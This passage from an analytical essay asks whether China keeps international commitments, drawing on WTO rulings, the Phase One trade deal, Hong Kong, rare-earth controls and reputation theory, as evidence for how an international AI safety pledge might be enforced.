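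The type of rule probably explains much of this disagreement. Any foreign buyer can see when China has abolished an export duty, but after China opens a licensing system, officials can still refuse licenses. Webster's charge is therefore strongest for services and licenses, and an AI pledge that depended on officials approving or inspecting models would be more like those than like a duty.

A good record of complying with rulings also doesn't show whether China keeps its obligations when nobody brings a case. According to the Cato post, general compliance with WTO obligations is harder to assess because the facts usually come out only in a case. Some conduct is also difficult to challenge. Zhou cites reports that Beijing restricted imports of Australian coal through informal instructions to state-owned importers, which left Australia no formal measure to take to a panel.

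### How China can lose a case and still gain

WTO remedies apply only to the future. A member that loses a case must end the breach but owes nothing for the years it lasted, so members benefit from delaying.

In April 2010 China imposed duties on American electrical steel, which is used in transformers and similar equipment. The United States successfully challenged the duties, but they stayed in place until April 2015. Duties on American broiler chickens lasted about seven and a half years, from August and September 2010 to February 2018. Zhou counts the rulings on both sets of duties as implemented.

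Under China's procedure, when the country loses a case over such duties, its commerce ministry opens a new investigation. The duty stays in force during the investigation, and the ministry may decide to keep it afterwards. These duties normally expire after five years unless a review extends them, so the steel duties lasted about as long as they might have if nobody had complained.

Other breaches gave an industry time to grow. The case over discriminatory charges on imported car parts took about three and a half years, and by the time China dropped the charges, it had the world's second-largest car industry by volume. China later heavily subsidized electric and other new-energy vehicles. The car-parts ruling did not prevent this because a ruling covers only the measures in that case.

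China can also repeat a breach. It set its export duties and quotas on raw materials year by year, which made them easy to remove and to bring back. In 2016, a year after China complied with the second of two rulings on such restrictions, the United States and the EU challenged the same kind of restrictions on other materials. China quickly removed those too.

None of this is unique to China, which has learned to use the system as the United States and the EU do. The United States kept using "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that inflates them, despite a series of rulings against it. Zhou adds that the United States and the EU have faced the most proceedings over failure to comply and the most requests to retaliate.

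### Why China complies at all

Zhou gives several reasons for China's compliance, including its reputation and its legal capacity, but puts most weight on whether ending a policy suited Beijing's economic plans. Dropping the chip rebates, the wind subsidies and the charges on car parts did those industries little harm. Lifting the export duties fitted plans to reform the raw-materials industries. Reformers could also use the WTO as outside pressure for changes they already wanted.

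*How China Outsmarts WTO Rulings in the Wind Industry* (2015) takes a harsher view of China's behavior, which it calls "convenient compliance". China adopts industrial policies freely and removes them once another government challenges them at the WTO. The article attributes this to calculation rather than acceptance of international norms. Chenxi Wang, who also studied how China kept developing key industries after losing cases, adds that WTO rules leave governments considerable room for industrial policy and that the complaining governments caused some of the delay.

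On these accounts, many of the rulings required little change from China, which weakens the WTO record as evidence about a demanding pledge. But the judges still seem to have mattered. China dropped the wind subsidies just after the United States complained, which would be an odd coincidence if it had been about to drop them anyway. The policies were useful to Beijing, and it gave them up when keeping them meant a public case it would probably lose. Even if this was "convenient compliance", it suggests that WTO dispute settlement works, although late and only when someone sues.

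### The Phase One deal

The Phase One trade deal was binding and in places very precise, but it had no neutral judge to rule on a breach. President Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed it on 15 January 2020, after the United States had put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods and China had responded with tariffs on $110 billion of American trade. China promised to buy more from the United States, protect trade secrets, stop pressing foreign firms to hand over technology, and widen access to its farm and financial markets.

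If the two governments could not resolve a complaint within 90 days, either could take proportionate action, but the deal did not specify what kind. Each government was therefore left to judge whether the other had complied. On the scale used by Abbott and colleagues, the deal belongs with the US–Soviet arms treaties, high on obligation (legally binding) and low on delegation (third parties have little authority to rule on disputes).

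The purchase targets left almost nothing to interpret. China committed to buy $227.9 billion of American goods and services in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, a total of $502.4 billion. That was $200 billion more than two years of purchases at the 2017 level. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, found that it bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of the total. This was $13.6 billion less than two years at the 2017 level, so China bought none of the promised increase.

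The table combines the increases listed by the Congressional Research Service with Bown's results.

| Category | Promised increase over two years | Share of the full target that China bought | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% | Carmakers had moved production out of the United States; regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% | American exporters lacked the capacity |
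| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% | The pandemic stopped most travel |
| Agriculture | $32 billion | 83% | Soybean sales recovered, but only to their level before the trade war |

#### Why the purchases fell short

Bown thinks the targets were problematic from the start and that both sides showed some bad faith in signing them. American energy companies reportedly told the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not supply the promised amounts. Before a US–China summit in May 2026, Bown called the commitments "completely unrealistic" in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*.

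The pandemic is a good explanation for the shortfall in services, since tourism and business travel fell by 90 per cent in 2020. It doesn't explain well why China bought too few goods from the United States, because China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose 31 per cent in 2021.

The trade war was one reason Chinese purchases of American goods were low. The deal left most American tariffs in place and did not require China to remove its retaliatory tariffs, which may have discouraged private Chinese buyers and left more of the buying to state companies. Bown estimates that American exports to China from 2018 to 2021 were about 19 per cent lower than they would have been without the trade war or the deal.

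Chinese policy also played a part. The Congressional Research Service partly blames Beijing's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. It also says China rushed shipping containers home from American ports before exporters could refill them, which may have held back some sales. The lack of aircraft orders is perhaps the best evidence that China was unwilling to buy more. The deal counted orders as well as deliveries, so Chinese airlines could have ordered planes for later years. By the end of 2021 nobody had publicly announced additional orders, and the Biden administration complained that Chinese policy was holding back sales.

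The shortfall therefore breached the text, but it is weak evidence that Beijing never meant to comply, because some of the targets were impossible for any government to meet in 2020.

#### The other chapters

Much less is certain about the promises that did not involve purchases. China removed some unscientific barriers to American farm goods, reduced some limits on foreign ownership in finance, and licensed a few American firms. Bown considered the commitments on farm barriers, intellectual property and finance worth keeping. The chapter on technology transfer banned forcing firms to hand over technology, which Beijing had always denied doing. China's foreign investment law, in force from 2020, also bans officials from doing this, though Zhou expects enforcement to remain hard to monitor.

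On 24 October 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into whether China had kept the deal. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) alleges apparent failures on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and finance, but gives no specific examples. It also puts the promised purchases at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. Both totals are higher than Bown's, but the share China bought is about the same, at roughly 59 per cent.

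In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still discussing what USTR might do if it found a breach. USTR will be both complainant and judge. Without a ruling, a third government trying to learn whether China kept its commitments on trade secrets has only an accusation to rely on.

Corn and wheat allow a small comparison between the deal and a WTO ruling in the same years. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled against how China ran its grain import quotas, which it had left partly unfilled. Once China began to comply, imports rose, and American sales of both crops beat expectations. In 2020–21 China's imports from the rest of the world averaged roughly 350 per cent above 2017 levels for corn and 200 per cent above for wheat. A promise to buy American would not explain purchases from other countries, so Bown doubts that the deal explains the increase in American sales. The ruling may explain some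 of it, although higher Chinese demand for grain could have produced the same figures.

### Which of the three properties matters most

WTO rules, the Phase One deal, the Law of the Sea convention and the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong all bind China in law, although no court can rule on a breach of the Joint Declaration. China has honored some of these commitments much better than others, and their binding form can't explain the difference, though it may still help.

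Precision mostly makes a breach visible. The deal stated its purchase targets in dollars, so everyone knows how far China fell short, but this did not lead China to meet them. Vague WTO rules have worked reasonably well because a panel can decide what they mean in a particular case. Without a panel, precision matters more because it is the main defense against a state interpreting its commitments to suit itself.

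Delegation remains the most plausible explanation of the three, although the South China Sea award shows that it is not enough on its own. The consequences of a ruling seem to matter too. Of the WTO, Phase One and the South China Sea tribunal, only the WTO has brought regular compliance. It provides a neutral finding and lets the winner retaliate lawfully if the loser ignores it. Phase One allowed retaliation without a neutral finding, and the South China Sea tribunal's ruling did not authorize retaliation.

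This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases. The sea award concerned territory, and some of the Phase One targets were out of reach, so both might have failed under any design. States may also accept judges mainly where losing would do them little harm. That objection is weaker for the WTO than for most treaties, because China had to accept its whole dispute system and could not exclude the subjects it cared about.

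The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning at the end of 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States and the EU have both done this. China joined a group of members that use arbitration for appeals instead, but it also appealed to the defunct body after losing a complaint about American duties on solar products. Zhou expects China to have less and less reason to comply if the system stays broken. If China's compliance did fall while its obligations stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the judges had been a major reason it complied.

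Countries would probably comply more with an AI pledge if a body had the authority to establish whether a company had tested its models, and other signatories could then impose a penalty. Calling the text a treaty would probably help less. But these terms would also give Beijing more reason to refuse the pledge, especially if the body could examine systems that bear on national security.

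## Will the balance of power shift while the commitment lasts?

Retaliation deters only a state that needs what its partners can withhold. In 1984, when China promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for 50 years, it needed a lot from Britain and other Western economies. It needs less from them now, though the promise's terms have not changed. A government that had good reason to keep a pledge when it signed can later have little to lose by breaking it. Partners who expect this may not believe the pledge in the first place, which is known as the commitment problem.

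### A promise nobody can enforce

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard account. War is costly, so two rational governments should always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to be generous later.

In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Both value each year at 80 per cent of the year before, so holding it for ever is worth 5. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 40 per cent from next year, and fighting would do it damage worth 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 2.5 to it (70 per cent of 5, minus 1). If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. After that, the rising state will concede only as much as the declining state could expect to gain by fighting, which is worth 1 next year (40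 per cent of 5, minus 1), or 0.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8, so the declining state attacks.

The rising state could prevent the war by promising to concede about twice as much from next year on. Both sides would do better than by fighting, but nobody could make the rising state keep its promise. Neither government misunderstands the other or wants a war. Fearon adds that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect a future attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise Austria that it would show restraint in the Balkans once its army had grown, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

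In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, creates the danger in three situations that Fearon had treated separately. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms a little at a time. Debs and Monteiro, as summarized in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, add that the problem arises when a state can keep its military investments secret or ambiguous. If rivals could fully observe each other's investments, they could deter a dangerous build-up before it changed the balance.

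### A small model of a pledge

Few broken pledges lead to war, but the same reasoning applies when the worst a partner can do is stop cooperating. Let *g* be what a state gains, once, by breaking a pledge. Let *b* be the benefit it gets each year from its partner's cooperation, and *r* the value it puts on next year relative to this one. If the partner would respond to a breach by ending cooperation for good, the state would lose *rb* next year, *r*²*b* the year after, and so on. These losses add up to *rb*/(1 − *r*), so the state keeps its pledge as long as

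*g* < *rb*/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 10, future cooperation is worth 40, so the state passes up a gain of 30 from breaking the pledge. Suppose it then grows stronger and finds other suppliers and markets, so that its partner can withhold only 6 a year. Future cooperation is now worth only 24, so the state breaks the pledge.

| What changes | *r* | *b* | *g* | Value of future cooperation | Result |
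|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 10 | 30 | 40 | Kept |
| The partner can withhold less | 0.8 | 6 | 30 | 24 | Broken |
| The gain from a breach rises | 0.8 | 10 | 45 | 40 | Broken |
| Leaders care less about the future | 0.7 | 10 | 30 | 23 | Broken |

Only the second row depends on a shift in power. A crisis at home could raise *g* or make leaders less patient, and to outsiders the resulting breach would look the same as one caused by a shift in power. Patience can also outweigh a loss of leverage. If *r* is 0.95, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, future cooperation is worth 114 even when *b* is 6.

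Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, so the model is useful mainly for showing what to look for. A country's growth can raise *b* as well as lower it. As China's economy grew, its exporters came to depend more on foreign customers, which gave those customers' governments more to withhold. A partner that withdraws benefits for some other reason also lowers *b*, because it has less left to threaten China with.

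### How easily China could do without the deal

Kastner, Pearson and Rector offer a way to judge China's leverage one field at a time. They ask how well China would do without a given international regime (its "outside options") and whether the regime could work without China (its "indispensability"). In their theory, a rising power with poor outside options will invest in the regime. If its options are good, its choice depends on whether the regime can work without it. If the regime can, the rising power will leave the work to other countries. If not, it will threaten to withhold support until it wins concessions ("hold-up").

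Suppose governments plan a system for warning one another about dangerous failures in AI models. If Chinese companies could learn about most failures from public reports anyway, China would have little reason to pay for the system. If the warnings would also be of little use without those from China, it could ask for something in return, perhaps looser limits on chip sales.

The book *China's Strategic Multilateralism* classifies how China's approach changed in four fields. "Accept" here means going along with a regime without contributing much.

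| Field | Earlier approach | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Order in Central Asia | Accept | Invest |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Accept | Accept, but invest selectively over North Korea |
| Global finance | Accept | Hold up |
| Climate negotiations | Hold up | Invest |

China grew stronger throughout, yet it became more cooperative on climate and in Central Asia and less cooperative on finance, so a general rise in power cannot explain both changes. Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2020), in *China and Global Governance*, conclude that it is a mistake to call China simply a "revisionist" or a "status-quo" power.

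Their theory is about how much China contributes to running a regime, which is different from compliance, since a state can obey every rule and still leave all the work to others. But the two are related, because a government that could manage without a regime has less to lose by breaking its rules.

### Did China hold back while it was weak?

Doshi (2021) gives a more sweeping version of the power explanation in *The long game*, a study of Communist Party documents. Doshi, who later served in the Biden administration, argues that China's strategy has followed its leaders' view of American power. From 1989 to 2008, they considered the United States a serious threat and followed the guideline of "hiding capabilities and biding time". After the 2008 financial crisis, they thought America was weakening and began building China's influence in Asia. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU and Donald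 Trump's election that year persuaded them to extend the effort worldwide.

This account makes China's early good behavior look temporary. Doshi says Beijing joined the WTO partly to stop Congress from threatening its trade status, and joined Asian regional bodies partly to slow them from inside. If so, the commitments most at risk are those China made before 2008, when it had less choice.

Doshi's best evidence is that party leaders tied the guideline to the "international balance of forces". But his book is about grand strategy, and other specialists doubt that China has one. Doshi quotes Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of international relations, saying that no strategy could cover all of China's national interests. The dates also fit China's commitments only loosely. China rejected the South China Sea award in 2016, which fits, but it was still carrying out WTO rulings years after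 2008. China also wasn't always restrained while it was weak. Zhang (2019) finds that it used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, then refrained from 2000 to 2006, when it was stronger.

M. Taylor Fravel's work on territorial disputes suggests the opposite. China has used force in only six of its 23 disputes since 1949, and *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) finds that it usually did so when its position in the dispute was getting worse. Fravel measures that position by how much of the contested land a state holds and how well its forces can reach the rest.

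In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, after Moscow had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and begun patrolling more aggressively. In 1988 China seized six reefs in the Spratlys, where it had held nothing while Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines had occupied 15 features since 1980. But China has made substantial concessions to some much weaker neighbors, such as Burma and Kazakhstan. Fravel admits that the theory does not explain China's assaults on hilltops along the Vietnamese border in the early 1980s.

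These findings are compatible with Fearon's theory, in which the declining state attacks. They contradict the common assumption that China becomes more aggressive as it grows stronger. But Fravel studied the use of force, and a state that is winning a dispute may ignore its promises without needing to fight.

Fravel was also too optimistic about the Spratlys. He judged that China's growing navy and its 2002 declaration with Southeast Asian states had "neutralized" the dispute. China has since built military bases on seven features there. Taffer argues in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs* that such developments are a reason to re-examine how scholars explain China's territorial conduct, and suggests that conciliation and escalation may both be ways of strengthening its claims.

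Fravel's theory can explain some of China's later actions. China took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012 after the Philippines moved against Chinese fishermen there. It began regular patrols near the Senkaku Islands that year after Japan's government bought three of the islands from a private owner. The bases are harder to explain this way, since no rival was strengthening its position on anything like that scale.

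A forecaster should therefore worry about a shift in power in either direction. China might drop a pledge because it no longer needs its partner, or because it fears falling behind if it keeps the pledge.

### Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the *Joint Declaration* on Hong Kong in December 1984. Britain agreed to hand over the territory on 1 July 1997, and China set out how it would govern it afterwards:

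- Hong Kong would have "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence.
- Its courts would be independent and have the power of final judgment.
- Its own government would be responsible for public order.
- The law would protect freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association.
- These policies would "remain unchanged for 50 years", which means until 2047.

Britain and China registered the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong at the United Nations in June 1985, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook. Cohen (2019) notes in *Law and Power in China's International Relations* that it is a binding treaty with no provision for ending it.

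*Hong Kong growth stable in past 20 years, but well below Shanghai* (Chen, 2017) reports that Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18 per cent of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3 per cent twenty years later. Hong Kong kept growing, but the mainland grew much faster.

On 30 June 2017, the day before the handover's twentieth anniversary, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document that no longer had any "realistic meaning". Cohen reads this as an attempt to deny Britain any right to protest. On 30 June 2020, China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong without putting it to the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. It lets Hong Kong's leader choose which judges may hear security cases, and it allows a mainland security office in the city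 to take over some cases and send them for trial on the mainland.

#### The British charge and the Chinese reply

Britain called the law a clear and serious violation of the declaration. In March 2021, after Beijing also rewrote the city's election rules, Britain declared China to be in a state of "ongoing non-compliance". Beijing replied that Britain had no right to supervise Hong Kong after 1997, and that the policies in the declaration were China's own statement of intent, not a promise to Britain.

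This reply has some basis in the wording, because China "declares" its Hong Kong policies in its own name. But in a later paragraph both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations", and the next paragraph makes the declaration and its annexes "equally binding". The guarantee was also to last 50 years from the handover, so it could hardly have expired when the handover took place.

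Britain's case is stronger on courts and policing than on elections. China reserved only foreign affairs and defence for itself, and trials on the mainland are hard to reconcile with its promise that final judgment would rest in Hong Kong. The new election rules cut the directly elected seats from half the legislature to 20 of 90, but China had promised only a legislature "constituted by elections", without saying how many seats the public would fill. It had promised even less about the city's leader, whom Beijing would appoint after "elections or consultations".

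#### Power or protest?

China's growing strength does not explain the timing of the security law well. Most of the fall in the size of Hong Kong's economy relative to the mainland's came early, and by 2010 the ratio was already down to about 4 per cent. Beijing did not pass the law until ten years later.

The 2019 protests explain the date much better. They began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland, and grew into the largest challenge to Beijing's authority in the city since the handover. Protesters broke into the legislature that July. In October the party's Central Committee called for stronger national security law in Hong Kong, and in November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. Legislative elections were due the following September.

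Hong Kong was also still valuable to China. Capital Economics' *Hong Kong's role as a gateway to China at risk*, written during the protests, described the city as the main channel for money moving between China and the world. Finance had grown from 10.4 per cent of Hong Kong's economy in 1996 to 19.7 per cent in 2018 (Liu 2020). Beijing cracked down even though some commentators had expected the city's financial role to deter it. In the model, *b* was lower than in 1997 but far from zero, and the protests raised *g*, the value to Beijing of ending the city's autonomy in security matters.

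But protest alone does not explain Beijing's response. In 2003 about half a million people marched against an earlier security bill, and Beijing accepted the Hong Kong government's decision to shelve it. The city's economy was then about a tenth the size of the mainland's. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2019 protests were longer and more violent and Xi Jinping had replaced a more cautious leader. Still, by 2019 China had less to lose by imposing a law.

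China's compliance had also begun to slip before 2019. Cohen describes how the publisher Lee Bo disappeared from Hong Kong in 2015 and the billionaire Xiao Jianhua in 2017, both allegedly taken by mainland agents. Neither government disputes that the declaration forbids mainland police to operate secretly in the city. Power probably explains why compliance gradually eroded and why Beijing was ready to impose the law, while the protests explain why it did so in 2020.

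### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals whose uses include magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2012, the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties on these metals at the WTO. China lost the case in 2014 and dropped both the quotas and the duties between January and May 2015.

Ten years later China restricted exports again, this time through licences. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, it began requiring exporters to get a licence for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. On 9 October it announced controls on five more and claimed the right to license goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, and China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April ones.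 In January 2026 it banned exports to military users in Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, including the controlled rare earths.

#### China's legal defence

WTO rules have not changed since 2015. They generally forbid governments to restrict exports by quota or licence, but a member may take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in military supplies and emergencies in international relations. In the earlier case, China said its restrictions protected the environment and scarce resources. Now it says the metals have military uses, that licensing them is normal international practice, and that civilian buyers who meet the requirements will get licences.

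This defence is more plausible than the old one. Missile makers need these magnets, and since 2022 the United States has cited national security for its own limits on chip sales to China. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, so a panel could reject China's. The suspension weakens the defence most, because a government that trades away a security measure in a tariff dispute seems to have wanted it at least partly for leverage. But the United States did the same when it suspended one of its own export rules as part of the truce.

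No panel has ruled on the controls, so China's conduct is best described as resting on a contested reading of the text rather than as a proven breach. If the United States brought a case and won, China could block the result by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. China has given up that option against the EU and Japan because all three belong to a group of members that use arbitration for appeals instead.

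#### What changed after 2015

China's overall power relative to the United States had not grown much. By Doshi's account its economy had reached 60 per cent of the American one by 2014, and ten years later it was only slightly above that at market exchange rates. Its share of the world's rare earth mining had fallen from more than 95 per cent in 2010 to about 70 per cent in 2024, although it still refined around 90 per cent. China also had this leverage when it was weaker. In 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, traders reported that rare earth shipments to Japan had stopped, and Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

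A better explanation is that the United States had already withdrawn much of the cooperation it could have threatened to withhold. By April 2025 Chinese exporters faced steep American tariffs whatever Beijing did about rare earths, so *b* had fallen without any increase in Chinese strength. Beijing also stood to gain more from a breach, because it might force Washington to back down.

That explanation works less well for Europe and Japan, which had not imposed comparable tariffs. The April licences covered exports to every country, and some European car-parts makers had to stop production lines within weeks. China may have wanted to prevent resale to American buyers, or judged that Europe and Japan could do little to retaliate. The second motive fits Kastner and colleagues' idea of hold-up, since manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese refiners.

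A long-lived AI pledge would raise the same problem whichever way the balance of power shifted. The gap between American and Chinese models would affect what China stood to lose, and that gap could change within a year or two, the kind of rapid shift that worries Powell. A pledge would probably last longer if it gave China a yearly benefit it could not easily get elsewhere. If partners withdrew that benefit over an unrelated quarrel, China would lose one of its main reasons to comply.

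## What would a breach cost China abroad?

When a state breaks its word, its partner may stop cooperating, but that is only one of the costs it risks. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Guzman argues that even purely selfish states will often obey international law because they fear three consequences. Thompson, in an essay on the book, describes them roughly as follows:

- Reciprocity: other governments stop cooperating in return.
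- Retaliation: other governments punish the offender, for example with sanctions.
- Reputation: other governments trust the offender less, so it finds fewer partners for later agreements.

Retaliation also hurts the country that carries it out. American tariffs on Chinese goods, for example, raise prices for American buyers. Reciprocity can be self-defeating when an agreement protects everyone. If China let a company release a dangerous AI model without testing it, other governments would gain nothing by letting their own companies skip the tests. Observers lose nothing by thinking less of a country that breaks its commitments, so Guzman expects reputation to work where reciprocity and retaliation fail.

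### The chance of detection

China would suffer these losses only if somebody found out about the breach. The earlier model, in which a state passed up a gain of 30 to avoid losing future cooperation worth 40, assumed that its partner would certainly notice a breach. If *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss that follows, the expected loss from a breach is *p* × *L*.

| Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected cost | Result when the gain is 30 |
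|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 | Kept |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | Broken |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | Kept |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | Broken |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak monitoring, but only to a point, because partners will not carry out a threat that would also hurt them badly. Partners are also more likely to discover a breach the longer it continues. If they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they have a 67 per cent chance of discovering it within five years, although by then the offender has had years of benefit.

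Detection also involves tracing a breach to the Chinese government and convincing other countries that it happened. If partners have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a breach, a 50 per cent chance of then tracing it, and a 50 per cent chance of then convincing others, the chance that all three happen is only 20 per cent. A single government can quietly stop cooperating on its own suspicions, but joint sanctions and a worse reputation in third countries usually require evidence that the government can show to others.

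False accusations also weaken deterrence. If partners would punish a breach 60 per cent of the time, but would also punish a compliant state 20 per cent of the time, cheating raises the risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points. If punishment means a loss of 40 units, cheating adds 16 units to the expected loss, rather than the 24 it would add if partners never punished compliant states.

Detection may be the weakest part of an AI pledge. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a banned gas leaves traces in the air, but a company that skips a safety test leaves little for outsiders to measure.

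### One reputation or several?

Guzman compares the damage from a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest where the stone lands and weaker further out. In *The limits of reputation on compliance*, the legal scholar Brewster (2009) doubts that the damage has to spread to other issues at all. For example, a newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules, yet keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Observers who understood why it broke the trade agreement would trust it less on trade and more on the environment.

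Reputation does little to deter breaches if it stays within one field, because a government that breaks a human rights treaty would still be invited to join trade and security agreements. Brewster adds that even the governments with the worst human rights records are still invited to join new human rights treaties. Exclusion is also a poor punishment when an agreement needs everyone to take part. Shutting a large polluter out of future climate treaties would do more harm than its original breach, and the same would probably be true of shutting China out of an agreement on dangerous AI.

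Brewster also points out that governments, not states, decide whether to comply. A president about to leave office has little reason to protect a reputation that a successor will use. A dictator who feels secure may care about the country's reputation for decades, while one facing a revolt may not care at all. By this reasoning, China's leaders should value their country's reputation more than most elected governments do, but only while they feel secure. Observers who expect the Communist Party to stay in power also have less reason to forgive a breach when the top leader changes.

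The political scientist Jonathan Mercer raised a different doubt in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War. He argued that people attribute another state's unwelcome conduct to its character and its welcome conduct to its circumstances. If a rival backs down, observers think it had no choice, so it doesn't gain a reputation for weakness. Mercer was writing about resolve, but his argument extends to promises. If China kept a pledge, many Americans would credit American pressure, and if it broke one, they would blame China's character. China could then lose American trust by cheating but gain little by complying.

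#### An experiment with American adults

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested part of this with 1,515 American adults, after registering the hypotheses and main measures. Each read about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up, citing a threat from the other. Half also read that the build-up could be seen as breaking an earlier commitment (China's "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint). Takei then asked participants how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

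| Country building up | Likely to believe it, with no mention of a breach | Likely to believe it, after reading of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| China | 31% | 13% |
| Japan | 84% | 79% |

Both versions described the same build-up, so the difference comes from the mention of a broken commitment, not from the weapons. China, a rival of the United States, lost significantly more credibility than Japan, an ally. This fits Mercer's argument that people are quick to blame a rival's character.

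Respondents still supported working with Beijing on some international issues, rating the idea about 3.4 out of 5 whether or not they had read about a breach. Reading about one slightly lowered their trust in China's government but did not significantly lower their trust in Chinese citizens. On these wider measures, Takei found no evidence that a breach hurt China more than Japan.

One weakness of the experiment is that only 17 per cent of the people who read about China's broken commitment later answered correctly that the scenario had mentioned one. Some seem to have thought the question was about China's current behavior. Takei found similar results among those who answered correctly, but there were only 65 of them.

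An opinion survey also can't show how governments would react. Officials have intelligence reports, long experience of Beijing and interests of their own, and they may have discounted China's promises long before a breach. Respondents learned of the breach from the researcher, whereas real governments argue over whether one occurred. "Peaceful rise" is also a slogan, much vaguer than a pledge to test AI models. And Americans are only one audience. Beijing may care more about opinion in Indonesia or Brazil, where people don't see it as a rival. (Experiments on the Chinese public concern a separate cost, which leaders pay at home.)

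### Approval, isolation and the test ban

Governments may also value others' good opinion for its own sake. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston calls this "social influence". A government goes along with a rule to win praise or avoid criticism, without changing its mind about the rule's merits and without any payment or threat. Guzman defines reputation more narrowly, as whether others expect a state to obey the law. Brewster notes that a state can have an excellent record of keeping its treaties and still look like a poor global citizen because it joins so few.

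Johnston's main example is the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Signing was a large concession for China, which had carried out 45 tests by the usual count, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and so had much less data for designing smaller warheads or simulating explosions on computers. Chinese negotiators resisted at first and wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions, but they dropped that demand in June 1996. China held its last announced test on 29 July and signed in September. Johnston finds no bribe or threat that would explain this. He argues that Beijing did not want to be one of the few governments blocking a treaty supported by most of the world, including the developing countries it claimed to speak for.

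The argument is persuasive about why China signed, but how much China gave up is less clear, because it finished a series of tests just before signing and has never ratified the treaty. The United States hasn't ratified it either, and the Senate voted it down in 1999. If Johnston is right, that vote made it easier for Beijing not to ratify, because China would no longer stand out.

China still claims credit for having stopped nuclear testing. *Holding the line*, a July 2026 opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, presented the 30-year moratorium as a sign of restraint, reliability and responsibility, although the United States had already accused China of breaking it.

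#### The accusation of 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had voiced only "concerns".

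China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before accusing China.

The treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO (2026), said on the day of the speech that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time in question. Eleven days later, it added that it had recorded two very small seismic events then, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence.

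Other evidence is inconclusive too. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, picked up a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's test site. An explosion could have caused it, but so could an earthquake, and the two are harder to tell apart when most of the data come from a single good station. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one group of tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and a test might leave nothing visible from above.

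DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, found that this can make an explosion look up to 70 times smaller in salt and perhaps 20 to 40 times smaller in rock. A 300-ton test in rock would then look like an 8- to 15-ton test, far too small for the monitoring network to identify reliably. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur suits decoupling, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

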